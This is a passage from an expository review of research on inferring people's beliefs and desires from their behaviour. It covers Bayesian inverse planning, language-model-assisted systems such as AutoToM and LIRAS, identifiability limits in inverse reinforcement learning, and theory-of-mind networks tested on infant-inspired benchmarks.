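The office worker example shows why the first two simplifications do harm. Suppose the coffee is in the near kitchen, and the observer assumes that she knows this. Then her walk has a probability of 0.0009 whether she wants coffee or tea, so the observer must treat it as a slip and learns nothing about her. The effort of walking matters when the same thing is available in two places. If the far kitchen also had tea, an observer who counts steps would still give a probability of 0.80 that she wants coffee and thinks it is far away, because a tea drinker would rarely walk the extra distance. An observer who ignores the effort would think a tea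 drinker might go to either kitchen, and would give a probability of only 0.50.

The motion heuristic is a more serious rival, since it predicted people's ratings of beliefs as well as the full model did. On these ratings alone, people might be using simple associations between movements and beliefs. The evidence against this is in the other two columns and in how much fitting the heuristic needed. It had 10 weights fitted to people's ratings in the first experiment and a new set of 48 in the second. The researchers adjusted the full model mainly through β, which was 2.5 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. The full model's assumptions about how minds work carried over to a new question, as a good inductive bias should, while the heuristic's associations had to be learned again.

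The correlation of 0.91 for desires is a little less impressive than it looks. The animations fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and comes back". After controlling for type, the model's predictions barely correlated with people's ratings of desires (a partial correlation of 0.07), though those ratings hardly varied within a type. The result is therefore closer to evidence from seven cases than from 73. For beliefs, the partial correlation was 0.28, so the model captured some of the differences within types.

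Some of the model's subtler predictions were also right. The student pauses briefly when the far spot comes into view, and some animations end at that point. If a truck is parked in the spot, people take the pause as weak evidence that it isn't the one he hoped for. If the spot is empty, they can't tell from the pause which of the two missing trucks he wanted. The model makes the same distinction, although nobody gave it a rule about pauses.

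These results show that the model agrees with people, but they can't show whether the inferences are correct, because the animated student has no beliefs. Baker and colleagues think that people probably plan efficiently when walking to get food, and that inferences of this kind are often right. But they suggest that people may also assume others are rational in situations where they aren't, such as choosing between gambles. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that people interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are. A machine that copied human inferences perfectly would therefore be better at predicting what people think of each other than at finding out what people want.

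### Using a language model to build the model of the mind

Baker and colleagues had to write into their program where trucks could park on campus, what the buildings blocked from view, the penalty for each step, and which beliefs and desires to consider. A story about a barista and a jug of milk would need a different program. Language models can now do much of this work.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works in a loop to answer questions about what characters in a story believe or want.

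1. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, reads the story and the question and picks out the observable facts, such as what each person did and said.
2. It proposes which mental variables matter at the latest moment in the story, for instance what a character saw and what she believes.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, and the system discards the ones that are very improbable.
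4. It estimates the conditional probabilities, such as how likely someone with a given belief and goal would be to do what the character did. Ordinary arithmetic then combines these estimates into a posterior.
5. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds another variable. If that doesn't help enough, it includes an earlier moment in the story and tries again.

In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor then uses the jug to make the drink. The system was asked which milk Noor thinks is in the jug. Its first model left out her goal, so the system gave oat and almond 50 per cent each. It then revised the model to include her actions and her goal, and the probability of oat rose to 90 per cent, because someone who wanted to serve oat milk would be unlikely to use a jug she thought contained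 almond milk.

The system decides whether to continue by calculating a score:

score = −H − 0.02 × number of hidden variables

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty. With two possible answers, it is 0 if one is certain and 0.693 if they are equally likely. The system stops once the score reaches −0.693. Noor's story began with an entropy of 0.693, so even a small penalty for hidden variables put the score below the threshold. When one answer has a probability of 90 per cent, the entropy is 0.325, which is low enough for the system to stop.

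This rule saves a lot of work in long stories. In one story with 23 moments, Mark looks through several kitchen cupboards and is about to open the microwave. The system has to judge whether, if he wants salmon, he thinks it is in the microwave. It can answer with a probability of 0.998 from the last action alone, and it ignores the other 22 moments.

But the score measures confidence, not whether the answer is right. With three hidden variables and two possible answers, the system stops as soon as one answer reaches a probability of about 67 per cent. If GPT-4o's estimates strongly favour a wrong answer, the system will accept it. Zhang and colleagues report that the system sometimes suggests irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or misses a variable that matters.

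On five sets of theory-of-mind questions, AutoToM averaged 82.4 per cent correct, compared with 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o on its own. The best of three models trained to reason step by step, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, averaged 74.2 per cent. Most of AutoToM's lead over Gemini came from MMToM-QA, the set that includes Mark's story, where AutoToM scored 83.0 per cent and Gemini 54.0. Without that set, the lead falls from about 8 points to 3, and on each of the other four sets some other method equalled or beat AutoToM. The comparison also dates from early 2025, so it is little evidence of how AutoToM would perform against current models. The gain over GPT-4o is better evidence for the method, because the same language model does much better when it answers small questions and arithmetic combines the answers. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that models often correctly identify what a character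 believes but fail to use it.

The extra accuracy requires more computation. An earlier version of AutoToM, which averaged 80.9 per cent, used about 11,300 tokens and 30 calls to the language model for each question, where a plain prompt needs one call. Choosing the variables to suit the question improved accuracy and used fewer tokens. When Zhang and colleagues made the system always use the POMDP structure, accuracy fell to 72.0 per cent and token use rose to 15,000. Including every moment of every story used 21,600 tokens and reduced accuracy to 78.0 per cent, perhaps because irrelevant events interfered with the inference.

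### Leaving the planning to a planner

In AutoToM, the language model judges how likely an action is. In LIRAS, the system presented in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), the model only sets up the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which can read both text and images, translates written instructions into a small program that defines the objects, the possible actions and their effects. It also writes a description of the agent, including what the agent can see and what goals and beliefs it might have. Then it reads each frame of the animation, one grid square at a time. Finally, a conventional planning program works out how good each action would be for each possible combination of beliefs and desires, and applies Bayes' rule.

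Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on the food trucks and on animations of an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain to collect packages. The astronaut's path shows which terrain is tiring and which packages are worth having. The researchers also used mazes in which a player needs keys to reach one of several gems, and changed the rules between versions. The table gives correlations with people's average judgements. "Without the planner" means that Gemini received the same program and description but made the inferences itself. OpenAI's o3, a larger reasoning model, worked directly from the instructions and images.

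| Judgement | LIRAS | Without the planner | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut, value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut, cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Gems, one key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Gems, two keys for each door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Gems, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
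| Gems, keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Gems, two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The middle column is the most informative. Gemini had the same information in the same form, but on the food trucks its answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with people's judgments of what the student believed. Adding the planner raised the correlation to 0.80. So for this model at least, knowing the facts of the situation wasn't enough, and the assumption that people plan accounted for most of the improvement.

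On three of the nine judgements, o3 scored slightly higher than LIRAS, although the abstract describes LIRAS as better than the alternatives in all domains. In the gem tasks, both often matched people's average ratings about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half. LIRAS did better on beliefs and desires in the food-truck animations, on the value of the astronaut's packages, and on the mazes with reusable keys. In one of those mazes, the player walks towards a blue key. If a key works only once, people think the player wants gem B. If keys are reusable, the same key also opens the way to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally likely. LIRAS's answers shifted in the same way, but o3 rated A and B about equally likely when each key worked only once and favoured B when keys were reusable.

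LIRAS also did about as well as the hand-written model on beliefs about the food trucks (0.80 against 0.78). It did worse on desires (0.75 against 0.91), although the two studies analysed slightly different sets of animations and Baker and colleagues had tuned β to people's ratings. That is still a good result for a program that a language model wrote from the instructions. The generated programs contained errors, so the system had to keep producing new ones until one ran.

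### What still has to be assumed

Language models have removed much of the programming, but researchers still have to supply a good deal themselves. Ying and colleagues had to supplement the instructions given to people with a list of permitted actions, the size of the grid, and rules that people would take for granted, such as not walking through buildings. LIRAS works only where the world divides into discrete states, and it doesn't handle competition between agents well. Reading a picture one square at a time doesn't work for ordinary video, which makes up most recordings of human behaviour. Text-based systems have a similar problem. Ying and colleagues had a model describe their animations in words so that they could use AutoToM, but the descriptions were too inaccurate or incomplete to reason from.

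AutoToM needs less preparation, but it builds its models from a fixed set of variables, which includes observations, goals and beliefs (including beliefs about other people's minds) but leaves out habits and moods. It relies on GPT-4o for how people behave, and in Liu and colleagues' tests GPT-4o predicted that people would choose between gambles much more rationally than they do. Using a language model as the forward model therefore keeps the assumption of rationality and makes it harder to inspect, because there is no longer a β that a researcher can look up and change.

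Every version also depends on its list of possible explanations. In the kitchen example, the probability of 0.997 came from comparing four combinations. Suppose the observer adds a fifth, equally likely at the start, in which the worker wants to talk to a colleague in the far kitchen and the conversation is worth 5 to her. This explains her walk exactly as well as the coffee does, so the probability that she wants coffee and thinks it is far away drops to just under 0.5. Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal whether an explanation is missing. A language model's most useful contribution here may be to generate more possibilities than a programmer would think of, though it can also leave out the right one.

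These systems show how much an observer can infer from a few seconds of behaviour if it already assumes that people plan, and how poorly some models do without that assumption. But the researchers built the assumption in, and the systems interpret behaviour without learning from it how people think. To support the proposal, a network would have to acquire a similar bias by watching agents, with no planner built in.

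## Why the same behaviour fits different beliefs

In the kitchen example, an observer could work out what an office worker wanted and believed from one short walk, because the observer knew she was right about the tea. Suppose she may be wrong about the tea as well. Someone who wants coffee and thinks it is in the far kitchen will walk there with probability 0.953, and so will someone who wants tea and thinks it is there. If all combinations of wants and beliefs start out equally likely, each of these two explanations has a posterior probability of just under 0.5. The observer has learned that she thinks her drink is in the far kitchen, but not which drink she wants.

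Watching her make the same trip every morning for a year would not help. As with the red apples and green pears, both explanations predict every observation equally well, so any preference between them must come from the prior.

The observer needs a situation in which the two explanations predict different actions. Suppose the woman being observed sees a colleague carry the office's only jar of coffee into the near kitchen. The probability that she goes to the far kitchen is now 0.0009 if she wants coffee and still 0.953 if she wants tea. Going to the far kitchen again would therefore favour tea by about 1,000 to 1. Stopping at the near kitchen would favour coffee by only about 21 to 1, because a tea drinker would stop there by mistake about one time in twenty. Seeing her return with a cup of tea would not be conclusive, since she may have gone for coffee and taken what was available.

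### What choices leave open

A hidden quantity is identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. Economists have studied which hidden quantities are identifiable from choices in a field called dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists have done so in inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at nearly the same mathematics, including the formula for noisy rationality. Economists interpret the noise as passing preferences that the observer can't see, rather than as mistakes. The formula fits a worker who occasionally makes a mistake just as well as one who occasionally wants a longer walk.

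The central result is that choices reveal only differences in value. With β = 1,

ln(P(far) / P(near)) = value of going far − value of going near

If the worker goes to the far kitchen 95.3 per cent of the time, the difference in expected utility between going far and going near is 3. Let U be what her drink is worth to her, c the cost of a step, and p the probability she gives to the drink being in the far kitchen. If the near kitchen is 1 step away and the far one is 3, the difference is (2p − 1) × U − 2c, and many combinations of U, c and p make it equal 3.

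| Worth of the drink (U) | Cost of a step (c) | How sure she is that it is far away (p) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 100 per cent | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 100 per cent | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 75 per cent | 3 |

The worker in the last row wants her drink twice as much as the worker in the first row but is less sure where it is. The two behave exactly the same way, so their behaviour alone doesn't show which beliefs each one holds.

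Longer sequences of choices have the same problem on a larger scale. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, behaviour supplies ten probabilities. The rewards alone are 20 unknown numbers, and beliefs about where each action leads can add another 180. Some of the ambiguity has a regular form, called reward shaping. We can assign every situation an arbitrary number h, then add γ × (the expected h of the next situation) − (the h of the current one) to the reward for each action, without changing the person's behaviour. Here γ is how heavily the person weighs the next moment against the present. So someone who gets a reward on arrival may walk the same way as someone who gets a little for each step closer. But the two may behave differently if actions start leading somewhere else, for instance because a corridor closes.

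According to Rawat and Rust, a researcher can recover the rewards if they know the person's beliefs, the value of γ, and the reward for one action in every situation. A study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero. If that assumption is wrong, the model still fits the choices perfectly but gives the wrong rewards. For beliefs, economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities ("rational expectations"), which rules out false beliefs in advance.

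Watching the same person in two environments can replace some of these assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that doing so identifies rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. In the kitchen example, suppose the worker knows where her drink is, so that U − 2c = 3. She moves to a building where the far kitchen is only 2 steps away, and her choices there show that U − c = 4. The only solution to both equations is c = 1 and U = 5.

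But if she may be unsure where the drink is, the observer can learn only that c = 1 and (2p − 1) × U = 5 from the two buildings. Changing the distances further would never show how much she wants the drink and how sure she is separately. To tell these apart, the observer needs an environment that changes her beliefs in a known way, such as one with a glass door through which she can see the drink.

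### When the reward is known

If the observer already knows that U = 5 and c = 1, the same equation gives the worker's belief. If she goes to each kitchen half the time, she must think there is a 70 per cent chance that the drink is far away. In most of life observers don't know the rewards, but in professional sport they nearly do. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, assumed that a server wants only to win, and inferred what elite players believe about their own serves.

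A tennis server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. Anderson and colleagues estimated how well each direction actually worked for ten pairings of players, then looked for the beliefs that would make the server's choices sensible. Nadal won 71 per cent of his service games against Djokovic. He would have won an estimated 91.5 per cent by always choosing the best direction, provided that Djokovic did not adapt. The researchers attribute shortfalls like this mostly to mistaken beliefs about which serves work, rather than to an inability to choose well given those beliefs.

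The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the players are assumed to think. If Murray plans the whole game when he serves to Djokovic, the beliefs that fit his choices imply that he wins 58.4 per cent of his service games. If he thinks only about the current point, they imply 71.8 per cent. He actually won 72.1 per cent, and the researchers used evidence of this kind to reject the whole-game model for nearly every pairing. This check adds the assumption that professionals aren't wildly wrong about their own serves. That is reasonable, but most human activities don't have a similar record of results to check against.

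The assumption that players want only to win may also be wrong. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used the same database to study how much risk servers take, but assumed instead that players never make mistakes and may enjoy winning a long rally more than winning with a single serve. Dupuy estimated that 119 of 151 players prefer rallies, though the preference was statistically significant for only 76 of them. It lowers a player's chance of winning a match by about 2.4 percentage points. The two studies examined different decisions, so both may be right. But one explains a failure to maximise wins by false beliefs and the other by unusual desires, and we can't tell from a record of serves which explanation is better without assuming something about either the players' beliefs or their desires.

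### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails here. They divide a person into a reward function, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's habits and errors. They also assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

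Any reward function fits the behaviour if the planner is strange enough. The worker's walk has at least four explanations:

- She wants coffee and plans sensibly.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this walk whatever the rewards are.
- She gets a reward for exactly the steps she takes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates coffee, and always chooses what she expects to be worst for her.

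Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A few more lines of code can generate the behaviour from any planner and reward function that explain it, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The second and third explanations are little more than that description, which puts them among the simplest possible. The fourth is the sensible explanation with two minus signs added, one to the reward and one to the planner, so it is about as simple. An observer who prefers short programs therefore can't tell whether she loves coffee or hates it. If a machine acts for her, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

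The result requires a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. It wouldn't hold in a language designed to give the sensible explanation a one-character name and make everything else very long. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones. Their argument for this is weaker, but the problem with the minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. They point out that a realistic planner would need a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are errors.

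The argument is much weaker if the observer can assume something about people. Assuming noisy rationality with a positive β rules out the coffee hater, since she would choose worse actions more often than better ones. Assuming that only drinks and effort count as rewards rules out the worker who enjoys those particular steps. But the observer still can't choose between the coffee and tea explanations, because both describe sensible people.

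An observer can infer beliefs from behaviour, but only by making assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think can't come from observing behaviour alone. Asking someone what they want does not solve this, because their answer is also behaviour and the observer has to assume it is honest. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

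### What a wrong model of people does

Some wrong assumptions do more harm than others. If the worker's β is 0.5, she will make the longer trip about 82 per cent of the time. An observer who knows the cost of a step and thinks β is 1 will conclude that coffee is worth 3.5 to her instead of 5, but will still know what she wants.

Systematic errors make it harder to infer what a person believes and wants than random errors do. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. An observer who assumes noisy rationality, in which people make only random errors, can't tell this from the opposite case, in which the student overestimated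 the work and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasure may decide that the student enjoys writing all night, and a machine trying to help on that basis might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

Theoretical results support this worry. According to a summary in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a method that assumes people are noisily rational will identify the best actions, even with unlimited data, only if people take the best action more often than any other. Where actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. These results show that such errors can happen, but not how often they do.

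Human errors can also make inference easier if the observer knows what kind they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from both, so the observer can't tell which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

A more realistic model of people can improve predictions. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modelled planning depth as limited and varying with the situation, instead of making the usual assumption that it is unlimited. The share of actions predicted correctly in new episodes rose from 54.9 to 64.7 per cent in a simulated road-crossing task and from 62.9 to 71.8 per cent in a driving task. But the rewards inferred this way were consistent with those inferred under the usual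 assumption, so better prediction is not evidence of a new finding about what people want.

### Learning the model of people instead

Since nobody can list every human bias, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with a neural network. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. That assumption still allows the explanation with two minus signs, so they needed one more. In one version, the researcher knows the rewards for some tasks, trains the network on those, and uses it to infer the rewards for the others. In the other, the person is assumed to be close to rational, so the network starts as a rational planner.

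They tested both on simulated agents with built-in biases, such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, moving around a grid. Learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and this hurt the results far more than the learning helped. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need to combine learning with built-in knowledge of human biases. The test dates from 2019, and its main obstacle was the quality of one type of network, so better networks could change the result.

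Schwarzer and colleagues avoided that obstacle by leaving out the planner. Their network learns directly from examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, and it performed almost perfectly on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. In principle, the method works for any kind of behaviour, including gestures and badly failed attempts, as long as people behave the same way in training and in use. The paired rewards replace the assumption about rationality used in other methods. To get these rewards for real people, someone has to set the goals and trust that people pursued them, which is easier for a task like picking up a block than for a decision like choosing a career.

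All these methods treat the person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who is still finding out what she likes, for example by trying different kinds of film. What an observer can learn depends on how she learns. If the observer knows only that her average loss, compared with always choosing her favourite, shrinks towards zero, it can identify her favourite but not how much she likes anything else. She may stop watching comedies, for example, and the observer then can't tell whether she likes them slightly less than her favourite or much less. If she keeps choosing noisily, with a known β, while her estimates approach the truth, the observer can recover all her rewards relative to one another, because she still sometimes chooses the films she likes less. Suppose she settles at 70 per cent thrillers,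 20 per cent comedies and 10 per cent horror films. With β = 1, her reward from thrillers is ln(70/20), or about 1.25, higher than from comedies, and her reward from comedies is about 0.69 higher than from horror.

### Predicting behaviour in a new situation

Even an observer who knows what an agent wants, and knows that its beliefs about familiar situations are correct, may be unable to predict what it will do in a new one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for AI systems that choose what they believe is best. In the paper's example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B to help as many patients as possible. Of every 100 patients, 40 have good blood pressure. A cures all 40 of these and 20 of the others, while B cures 20 from each group. The AI knows all this and chooses A.

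Now the AI has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60 respond to A or B when their blood pressure is good, so A might cure anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of patients, and B from 20 to 80. Bellot and colleagues build two models of the world that both match everything observed so far. In one, A cures 80 per cent of patients and B cures 20, while in the other, A cures 40 per cent and B cures 80. The AI could believe either, so its past choices don't reveal which treatment it will pick.

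Past behaviour sometimes guarantees a prediction. By the theorem, an observer who knows nothing else about the patient can rule out B exactly when A's worst possible result is better than B's best. This is more likely when the new situation resembles common old ones. If 90 patients in 100 already had good blood pressure, each range of possible results would be only 10 points wide. If A then cured 60 of those 90 and B cured 30, the ranges would be 60 to 70 per cent and 30 to 40, and the observer could be sure that the AI won't choose B. When the condition fails, no analysis of the same data can rule out B. The proof assumes an agent that never makes mistakes, so real people are presumably harder to predict.

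A machine can still act sensibly when several explanations remain. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the action whose largest possible loss, across all the rewards that fit, is smallest. Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether the office worker wants coffee or tea. The right drink is worth 5 to her, the wrong one nothing, and water 3. Coffee could leave her 5 worse off than the right drink would, but water only 2, so the assistant brings water. Calculating the largest possible loss also shows whether it is worth collecting more data first.

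### The circularity objection

These results are a problem for the proposal, which is to extract a human-like bias from records of behaviour, partly by inferring the beliefs and desires behind that behaviour. That inference already requires a bias about minds, so the data can't be the only source of one.

The best reply is that a weak starting bias may be enough. The assumption that people usually do what they expect to get them what they want is short and general. It leaves open how far ahead they plan, what they fear and which mistakes they tend to make, all of which could be learned from data. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, with enough data, will be enough to infer the rest. The tennis study is encouraging evidence from real people. It assumed that servers want to win, and was able to learn about both their beliefs and their planning.

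This reply seems right in principle, but the evidence for it is thin. Shah and colleagues' version with the weakest assumptions had mixed results on simple simulated agents, and Schwarzer and colleagues' success depended on knowing the rewards during training. People's ability to make such inferences adds little support, because they may start with a rich bias. It is also unclear how weak the starting bias can be, since it has to decide between all the explanations that fit the data equally well.

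The objection applies more to explaining behaviour than to predicting it. The worker who loves coffee and the perverse one who hates it take the same walk, so a network can predict the walk without distinguishing between the two. This may be enough in familiar situations.

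## Neural networks that learn to predict agents by watching them

A network can be trained to predict behaviour without a built-in planner. By watching many agents, it might learn that they have goals and can be wrong about the world. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a network called ToMnet, which became the starting point for later work. The agents were programs moving around small grids, so ToMnet learned nothing about people in particular, but the experiments test whether behaviour alone can teach a network the kind of bias that inverse planning builds in.

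### How ToMnet works

ToMnet consists of three smaller networks. In each round of training, it receives recordings of an agent's past episodes and the beginning of a new episode.

1. The character network turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total summarises what kind of agent this is.
2. The mental-state network reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with the character summary, and produces a summary of the agent's present state.
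3. The prediction network takes both summaries and the current layout of the grid. It predicts the agent's next move, which object the agent will end up taking, and which squares it will pass through.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three of ToMnet's networks together to predict accurately, without specifying what the summaries should contain. This is a form of meta-learning, because ToMnet learns to model new agents quickly. Its weights come to act as a prior about agents in general, and each summary acts as a posterior about one agent.

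In the simplest experiment, each agent had its own fixed probabilities of moving left, right, up or down, or staying put. The researchers drew these from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of probabilities. With its parameter α at 0.01, most agents nearly always repeat one favourite action. With α at 3, they mix their actions. After an observer has seen an agent move left once, Bayes' rule gives the probability of left next time as

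(1 + α) / (1 + 5α)

After an agent has been seen taking an action once, the Bayesian probability that it will repeat the action is 96 per cent when α is 0.01 and 25 per cent when α is 3, compared with 20 per cent before the observation. ToMnet's predictions came close to the Bayesian answer for whichever population it had trained on, so it had learned a suitable prior just by watching.

In a harder experiment, agents with different preferences planned routes to one of four coloured objects. One agent in five had such a high penalty for walking that it usually took the nearest object. If an agent had once made a long trip to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange from anywhere on a new grid, but if it had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take a nearby object again. Baker and colleagues wrote the penalty for walking into their model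 by hand, whereas ToMnet learned from examples that an agent's effort to reach an object is evidence that it wants that object.

### Predicting agents with false beliefs

The agents in the false-belief experiment were neural networks with memory that could see only a 5 × 5 window around themselves. Each had to reach a star before taking its favourite object. One time in ten, the objects changed places just as the agent reached the star. An agent that couldn't see the change headed back to where it had last seen its favourite, as someone with a false belief would.

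Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on a version of the classic story about the moved object, with agents the network had not encountered before. An agent saw its favourite object and walked on to the star, and the objects then changed places either inside or outside its view. ToMnet's input covered the whole grid, so it always included the new location. ToMnet still predicted that agents would turn back to the old location if the change was out of their sight, and that they would be much less likely to do so if it was close by. Its predictions were less sharp than the agents' real behaviour, because it predicted that distant changes would have some effect even on agents that could not have seen them.

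The pattern was much the same when the training episodes contained no such changes. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a network can learn to allow for false beliefs just by watching competent agents with limited vision. A simpler explanation is that ToMnet may have learned that distant events don't affect an agent's next move, which gives the right answer on these grids without representing any belief. But ToMnet also handled a mixed population, where it had to infer how far each agent could see from that agent's past behaviour. So it had learned something about what agents can see, whether or not that counts as understanding belief.

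### A test borrowed from infant research

ToMnet was mostly tested on the same kinds of episodes it was trained on, so its success doesn't show how well it would generalise to other kinds. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test that requires more generalisation and that infants can also take. The observer watches short, silent animations of simple shapes moving around a grid. Eight clips introduce an agent, and a ninth shows it doing something either expected or unexpected.

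In one task, the agent goes to the same one of two objects in eight clips, and that object is always in roughly the same place. Then the objects swap positions. In the expected ninth clip, the agent goes to the same object in its new place. In the unexpected one, it goes to the old place and takes the other object. The first eight clips fit "it wants that object" and "it wants to be over there" equally well, so the observer's prediction for the ninth reveals its inductive bias.

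Researchers measure an infant's surprise at a clip by how long the infant looks at it. The equivalent measure for a network is its largest error in predicting the next frame or the agent's next move. The network gets a pair of clips right if this error is larger for the unexpected one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The benchmark supplies 28,000 background episodes for training, none of which shows unexpected behaviour. They present the elements of the test separately, so that some, for example, show an agent crossing the grid to a single object, and others show an agent repeatedly choosing between two objects right beside it.

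Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, tested 58 infants aged 11 months over video calls and compared them with three networks modelled on ToMnet. The infants looked longer when an agent went to a new object than when it went to a new place, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The networks made the opposite prediction. Infants also looked longer when an agent that had moved efficiently around obstacles later took an unnecessary detour.

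The networks shared this expectation about efficient agents, but didn't seem to assume efficiency by default. After watching an agent take needless detours, they expected more detours. Infants tended to look longer at further detours, as if they still expected the agent to take the short route. The difference in looking time wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence that infants assume efficiency by default is weaker than the evidence that they expect agents to want objects.

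In the other three tasks, infants did not show the pattern the benchmark counts as correct. When a new agent appeared, they tended to look longer at it than at the familiar agent that had changed its goal, perhaps because it was new. They showed no difference when the agent's usual object was out of reach, and no surprise when an agent fetched a key it no longer needed. A machine with a perfect score would therefore reason as the benchmark's designers think an observer should, which is not necessarily how an infant reasons.

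### A Bayesian model and later networks

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, got nearly perfect scores by extending inverse planning. Over the eight clips, their model learns which object each agent prefers and how efficiently it moves. If the model starts as though it had already seen the agent choose each object once, eight trips to a blue object raise the probability that the next trip will also be to blue from 50 to 90 per cent. A test clip counts as surprising if it sharply changes the model's estimate of the agent's goal or efficiency, or if the movement is very improbable.

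Two later networks improved on ToMnet-style designs. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) used a video transformer. *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduced IRENE, which represents each frame as a set of objects and the spatial relations between them. The table gives the percentage of pairs each system got right.

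| What the observer has to expect | Recurrent video network, 2021 | Video transformer, 2022 | IRENE, 2024 | Bayesian model, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wants an object, not a place | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| A new agent may want something else | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| An agent may settle for another object if its favourite is out of reach | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| An efficient agent takes the short path | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
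| An inefficient agent may not | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| The agent ignores the key if there is no barrier | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| The agent ignores the key if the barrier is not in its way | 77.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
| The agent fetches the key only if the barrier blocks its object | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

The transformer usually predicted that agents would pursue objects, but it didn't tie a preference to a particular agent. IRENE was better at distinguishing agents but scored at chance when it had to tell an object from a place. Each network seems to have learned some regularities in the clips but not the general idea that connects them.

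The comparison with the Bayesian model isn't fair, however, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model a planner, the rules for keys and barriers, and the exact position of everything on the grid. They also tuned its final judgement of surprise on artificial examples. Bortoletto and colleagues describe these examples as similar to the test, and left the model out of their own comparison for that reason. IRENE also avoids part of the problem, since it reads shapes, colours and positions from data files instead of pixels. In *AGENT* (2021), a related three-dimensional benchmark, a Bayesian planner also beat a ToMnet-style network, especially on unfamiliar kinds of test, but it needed an accurate reconstruction of the scene and built-in physics. These results show that the right assumptions are enough to pass, but not that networks can't learn them. The networks also date from 2021 to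 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what a large current model could do.

### Separating beliefs from desires

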